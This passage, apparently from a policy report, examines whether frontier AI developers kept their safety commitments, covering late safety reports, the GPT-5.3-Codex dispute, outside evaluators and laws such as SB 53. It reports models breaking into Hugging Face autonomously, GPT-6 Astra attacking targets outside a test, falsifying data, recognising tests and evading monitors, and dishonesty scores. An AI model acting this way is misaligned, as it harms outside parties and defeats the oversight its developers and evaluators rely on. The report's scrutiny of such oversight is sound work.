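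Such a list is also incomplete because companies decide what goes on it. A developer that abandons a model before announcing it need not tell anyone, whether the reason was fear of weapons use, poor test scores or lack of money, so there may have been many more cases of restraint than the public knows about. The known cases may also be unusually flattering, since a company has more reason to publicise a decision that makes it look careful than one that reveals how close it came to a mistake. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematical results without mentioning the misbehaviour.

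## Have companies kept the promises they made?

Companies have kept many of their promises, and critics have rarely been able to prove that they broke one. Proof requires a definite rule and public evidence of what the company did, and one or the other is often missing. A company can break a rule outright, read it so narrowly that it does not apply, change it before it applies, or publish so little that outsiders cannot tell whether it complied. These are different problems, though critics tend to call them all violations.

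### The White House commitments

The most systematic evidence concerns the oldest promises, the eight voluntary commitments made to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the commitments by 2024. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores at first and settled the rest with their colleagues.

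The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies got nothing. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 percent, but their description of the individual companies' scores fits 17.)

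A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. A company might guard its weights very well without disclosing how, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could itself weaken security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A zero there is much closer to a breach, because the company promised a public report and the researchers could not find adequate evidence of one. Even OpenAI missed two points under that commitment, for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses.

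The points are weak evidence too. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either. The scores can't show whether a company would have done the same without promising to. The White House commitments also never obliged anyone to hold back a model, so even a perfect score would reveal little about release decisions.

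### Has anyone checked the Seoul promises?

There seems to be no comparable study of whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments or follow their own frameworks. The exception is the promise to publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so by late 2025.

For the rest, outsiders depend heavily on the companies' own word. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have put most of their frameworks into practice, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still working on it. Anthropic's entry is based on its answer to the institute's survey. Such an answer can be honest but wrong, because a company may not know about its own lapses. Anthropic, for example, overlooked the gap in its classifiers when it wrote its first risk report.

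The remaining evidence comes from individual disputes. Journalists and campaigners raised most of them, so they are not a representative sample of releases.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google promised at the White House to publish safety results for each significant new model. In Seoul it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and to explain whether and how outsiders helped assess them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, which critics quoted by Fortune (2025) considered a breach of both promises. The model would be hard to class as minor, because Google advertised it as ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

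Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, argued instead that this was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

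In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name its outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It named three organisations that had tested the model and told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received it only after the release.

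In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argues that the late report violated the spirit of clause I and that Google's silence about government testers explicitly violated clause VIII. PauseAI is right to claim a violation only of the spirit of clause I, because the clause requires a company to assess a model before deployment but sets no date for publishing the results. The second charge is stronger, since Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly about the institute in April. But clause VIII has no deadline either, and Google did answer five months after the release.

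Google's delay in giving the institute access may be the more serious failing. According to British ministers, companies at the Bletchley summit agreed to let the institute test their models before deployment, and Google did not do that here. But the summit's joint statement is worded so weakly that Google did not breach it. Google faced no penalty either way, because the commitments were voluntary. British officials told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the institute still depends on companies choosing to hand over their models (Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026)).

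OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, while Google was still under criticism, and did not publish a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that there would be none because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". OpenAI probably broke no promise, since the White House and Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and its own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI decided for itself where the frontier was, and it later offered the model to ChatGPT subscribers. The same reason would not explain why OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February, 22 days before the tool's safety report. OpenAI said only that it had tested the tool rigorously.

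xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had yet to publish one. The article contains no explanation from xAI. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of public information on how it was carrying them out. It is harder to say what safety standard Grok 4 should have met, because xAI had only a draft framework when it released the model. The draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them.) xAI has since published model cards for later models, including Grok 4.5.

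xAI published its complete framework on 20 August 2025 and broke it almost at once by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty score was above the framework's limit of 50 percent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework calls for protections against misaligned behaviour when the company makes heavy internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project alleged that the protections were missing. If they were, OpenAI might have broken both its own rule and a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

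OpenAI did not claim to have the protections. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

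The intended rule makes sense, because a model trying to escape or sabotage research would probably have to work for a long time without help, and hacking skill alone might not be enough. But that doesn't make the existing rule ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also examined the wording, agreed.

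OpenAI's case was weak even on its own reading. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of programming tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The system card also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had published no threshold to compare it with.

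OpenAI was also inconsistent about the burden of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated the same model as lacking autonomy because it had not yet seen evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would have applied on either reading of the framework.

The California attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and no official finding on the allegation seems to have become public. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Ten months later there was still no new version, so outsiders could find the narrower rule in a system card but not in the framework.

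The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* that several experts, including Johnston, thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston admitted that the definition left room for dispute. It requires exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether those used on Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not say whether the models had crossed the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

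In August OpenAI introduced safeguards close to those the critics had wanted in February. Its automated monitoring now covered all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). California nevertheless sued OpenAI in November over the July breach and called its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

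Google faced a similar dispute the month of the Codex release. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

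That inference is plausible but unproven, since a mode that spends longer on each question can score higher without a new underlying model. But even if Google's first answer was true, it was inadequate, because the promise depended on how much performance had improved, not on whether the underlying model was new.

### What Anthropic admitted, and what it changed

The most precise admissions of broken rules come from Anthropic's review of its own compliance. When it replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it might have fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some provisional tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason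 step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The fourth was the missing safety buffer in one domain.

The missing techniques matter much more than the three-day delay, because a test that fails to bring out what a model can do may pass a dangerous model. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models low, and began to track such gaps. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. On the buffer, it noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict one reliably. Both responses are defensible, but in each Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had been able to do. Outsiders would probably never have heard about the delay if the company had not mentioned it.

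In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard before applying it for the first time. The standard was meant to protect model weights from most thieves, and originally made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to extend the exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision. Later that month it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4.

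Karnofsky doubted that the company could protect the weights from skilled insiders in time, which was a practical reason for the change. Anthropic also published the amendment with a marked-up copy of the text. But the timing makes it hard to see the old standard as a constraint. If Anthropic could not meet it in May, then under the policy it should have delayed the model or explained why it did not. After the amendment, Anthropic could say that it met ASL-3, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the earlier version. It made a much larger change of the same kind in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause.

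### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts could be true. A computer can mark answers to thousands of biology questions overnight, but experts still need time to look for unexpected dangers.

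None of OpenAI's promises set a minimum testing period, so a test lasting a few days didn't break any of them. System cards describe the tests a company ran, but readers can't tell from them what testers would have found with another month. The best evidence would come from the testers, but they often work under confidentiality agreements.

### Which kind of failure is most common?

Some of these cases belong under more than one heading. For example, a company may interpret a rule narrowly and also withhold the evidence that would show whether its interpretation was fair.

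| What the company did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule | Eight Seoul signatories without a framework; Grok Code Fast 1; Anthropic's late evaluations |
| Read a rule narrowly | Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental"; GPT-4.1 as not a frontier model; safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex; evaluations for Deep Think |
| Changed a rule before it applied | Anthropic's security standard; Anthropic's promise to pause |
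| Left outsiders unable to tell | Most companies' protection of model weights; Grok 4 at launch; government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro; the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex; the model behind Deep Think; OpenAI's shorter tests |

On this evidence, outsiders most often cannot tell whether companies have kept their promises. The most widespread clear breach is the failure to publish a framework, but most of the companies that failed to do so are not leading developers. When leading developers have had to defend a release, they have usually argued that the rule did not apply to it. That argument was fair for GPT-4.1, for example, but strained for GPT-5.3-Codex.

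The tally is rough and may undercount amendments. Zhu compared framework versions and found well over a hundred commitments that companies had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, but did not establish how many of them a company was about to have to meet. Anthropic's change in May 2025 was troubling because it affected a commitment the company was about to have to meet.

The small number of proven breaches is also poor evidence that companies comply. Critics could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded xAI's limit only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. If a company promises "sufficient" safeguards and keeps its reasoning confidential, critics have no such figures to check.

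## Who checks a release decision?

A company that doesn't publish its reasons for releasing a model still shows some of them to its board, staff, government testers and a few independent organisations. Most of these groups can criticise a release, but very few can prevent one.

### Checks inside the company

| Company | Who decides | Who else can block a release under the company's own rules |
|---|---|---|
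| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case for release depends heavily on what rivals are doing |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | The framework names nobody |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | The framework names nobody |
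| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | The framework names nobody |

The blanks mean that the framework gives nobody except the executives a defined part in the decision. The executives are still accountable, because any board can dismiss a chief executive.

OpenAI's board checks release decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, which has unusually strong formal powers. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release. OpenAI does not appear to have attributed any of its delays to the committee.

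Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval but is part of the company's management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, but these may come too late to affect a release. METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the report and long after Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model that section covered, had gone on sale.

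Employees see more than any committee does. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff more ways to report breaches of its policy, and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Its rules forbid retaliation. OpenAI's staff can report suspected violations too, but they may doubt that sharing concerns more widely is safe. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside review of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but argues that they could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

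### The British and American institutes

The UK and US governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies give them access voluntarily. Neither body can stop a release, although governments have other powers, such as the export controls the United States used against Anthropic in June 2026.

AISI has had fairly deep access to some models. For its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, it received OpenAI's internal policies, prototypes and versions of the models with some protections removed. The two teams met weekly, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

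OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. Before the release, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI therefore could not say whether the safeguards customers received worked.

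Developers can avoid this gap. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that o3's outside testers also received the final launch candidates.

CAISI also got early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked. It then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. Combined with another technique, the flaws allowed an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but customers had already been using the product. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks developers more generally for access before release.

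AISI can publish its own work, though it describes what models can do and leaves policy to others. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was "not intended to make policy recommendations" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A year later, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both already on sale. It had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the cyberattack safeguards in its public version, broke in on all 12 attempts (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

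### METR and Apollo Research

Independent organisations also test models by invitation, on terms that vary widely. Anthropic lists METR among its outside testers, alongside AISI and CAISI. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has contributed to several OpenAI system cards, including the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

METR's freedom to publish has varied by project. In 2025 OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, a condition that METR said applied to none of its other published reports. In 2026 METR read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its own assessment (METR, 2026). It also saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's later *Updated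 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on the same evidence.

METR has also done a risk assessment that was not tied to a single model or release. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

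| Evaluator | Who pays | Example of access | Example of time | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | Models with some protections removed | "Limited" for part of its work on GPT-6 Astra | Companies, in system cards; AISI, in its own reports |
| CAISI | American government | ChatGPT Agent before release | Before and after release | OpenAI, in the case of ChatGPT Agent |
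| METR | Mainly donors | Internal models and their reasoning | Four weeks for four companies | METR, sometimes with redactions |
| Apollo Research | Not disclosed in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | A near-final model and its reasoning | Three days for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, in system cards; Apollo |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. Because there is no common way to describe an evaluator's level of access, they propose one. Without it, a reader who sees that a respected organisation tested a model cannot easily tell whether the testers spent three days or three months, or whether they could read the model's reasoning.

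### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included summaries of several outside tests. METR and CAISI did not contribute a section.

AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

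AISI also concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had not tested whether Astra could do so, and it did not finish testing how well Astra could be monitored when the model was working as an agent.

Apollo found much less deception in Astra than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples mentioned that the model might be taking a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

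The other evaluators looked at misuse. Astra got the highest scores that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had yet recorded on two virology tests. With safeguards on, it refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security laboratory Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Its predecessor could solve 34 of the 226.

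None of these summaries recommends for or against release. The evaluators reported what they had measured and left the decision to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI accepted that Astra was harder to monitor. It said it was still confident in releasing the model because its alignment tests showed Astra respecting restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo's warning weakens that argument, but OpenAI had other evidence. When it replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks, Astra's actions raised about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor's. The difference remained in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested.

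So it is not clear that OpenAI released Astra against the evidence, but its system card does not explain how much weight the leadership gave to AISI's findings, or whether any outside result could have changed the decision. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model was aligned, but did not say what the limit was. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz noted was even better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell how close that model came to the limit.

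### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they are more likely to find problems that a short test would miss. Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

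METR is so far the only organisation with employee-level access at Anthropic, which has two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower studies and need permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with four organisations, each of which has a specific task. It promised them "deep access", including to some of its source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

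| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
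| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help correct unwanted behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

The two companies' publication rights differ most in what they can remove. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe what is missing and say whether it agrees with the decision.

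OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove any confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay could matter a great deal if a report arrived just before a launch. The reported terms of METR's work at Anthropic include no right to request delays.

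OpenAI's new terms are still better than those of its summer pilot. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses they found in its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

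Critics mostly compared the new agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements, for which no standards yet existed (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that he had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements when Altman had already promised this access, and that nobody had a good answer.

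The more important limitation for release decisions is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz noted while welcoming the agreements. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, because OpenAI intends to show how test results inform its release decisions.

Even with full access, a small team can read only a fraction of what a large developer produces. Three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). METR's six people at Anthropic have more time but have to cover the whole company.

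### What auditors and bank examiners have

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the analogy worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He called six researchers "a pilot" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

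Bank examiners and METR's staff differ more in legal power than in numbers. A bank examiner works for the regulator, has a legal right to see the bank's records and can start proceedings that force the bank to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. But they can publish their findings, whereas examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

A financial auditor is a closer comparison, since the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. American law includes rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. At a listed company, directors independent of management appoint the auditor. The auditor may not sell that company most kinds of consulting, and a separate body inspects the auditor's work. Congress introduced these rules after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting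 for the company as from auditing it.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with such rules, because Goodfire is helping to improve the training it assesses. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but somebody else should judge the result.

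Anthropic's Trust acts somewhat like the independent directors when it approves the reviewers of a risk report. For this process to match an audit, Anthropic would have to commission such a review every time, and the Trust would need the power to appoint and dismiss the reviewers itself.

To meet its reporting duties, a listed company must also have its accounts audited. A similar rule for AI could require an outside evaluator to test the final safeguards and publish an opinion before a company released a dangerous model. The company could still release the model after a bad opinion. But under such a rule, OpenAI could not have released GPT-5.5 until an independent evaluator had finished checking the repaired safeguards.

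The standard is the hardest part of a financial audit to copy. An auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules written by someone else. An evaluator who read all of OpenAI's confidential Safeguards Report on Astra could say whether the tests were sound and the results accurate, but would have no definite rule for judging whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Meta's pass marks would be easier to audit, though some of them are lax.

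## What do laws and governments now require?

In California, a large AI developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. But the company writes the framework, and officials cannot block a release on the grounds that the framework is too weak. New York has passed a similar law. European regulators can go further and order a company to withdraw a model. The US federal government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit a launch.

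| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
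| Can officials stop a release? | No | Apparently not | They can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no approval in advance |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the safety duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

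A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but only a rough guide to danger. If better training methods halved the computing power needed to build the model that could coach a novice, the model would be just as dangerous but might fall outside the law. State officials must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. But the Act does not specify where the thresholds should lie or how well the safeguards must work. A framework with no thresholds, like NVIDIA's in 2025, would be hard to defend if the company trained a model large enough for the Act to apply.

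The developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than the day it releases the model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

These rules would have simplified some earlier disputes. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when it released the model 22 days before its model card. Under SB 53, that label would not excuse a delay for a model above the computing limit, because almost any release to outsiders counts as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI also could not avoid the duty just by deciding, as it did with GPT-4.1, that a model was not at the frontier.

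SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but defines such incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. (A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.) Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so whether OpenAI had to report that breach would probably depend on the deception clause.

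Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, and members of the public have no right to do so, as National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) explains. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and lets them sue a company that retaliates. That protection may matter more than the penalty, because outsiders seldom see enough to detect a breach.

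No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and is asking the court to order changes at the company. SB 53 provides only for financial penalties when a developer breaks its own framework, so the state is presumably relying at least partly on other laws.

SB 53 does not let officials block a release. A company could publicly report a high risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day. It would break the Act only if its own framework ruled out such a release.

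### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

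The final version of New York's RAISE Act is aimed at largely the same companies as California's law. It requires the same frameworks and release reports and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The penalties can be higher for repeat violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

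New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. According to Davis Polk, the office can make and enforce rules, and the state's attorney general can enforce some of the duties. The office does not appear to have the power to block a release. But its rulemaking power could make New York's law the stricter of the two, because officials could demand more detail from developers without new legislation.

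Both state laws may face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, and the following month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. The task force had filed no lawsuits when Mondaq's *March 2026* was published.

### The European Code of Practice

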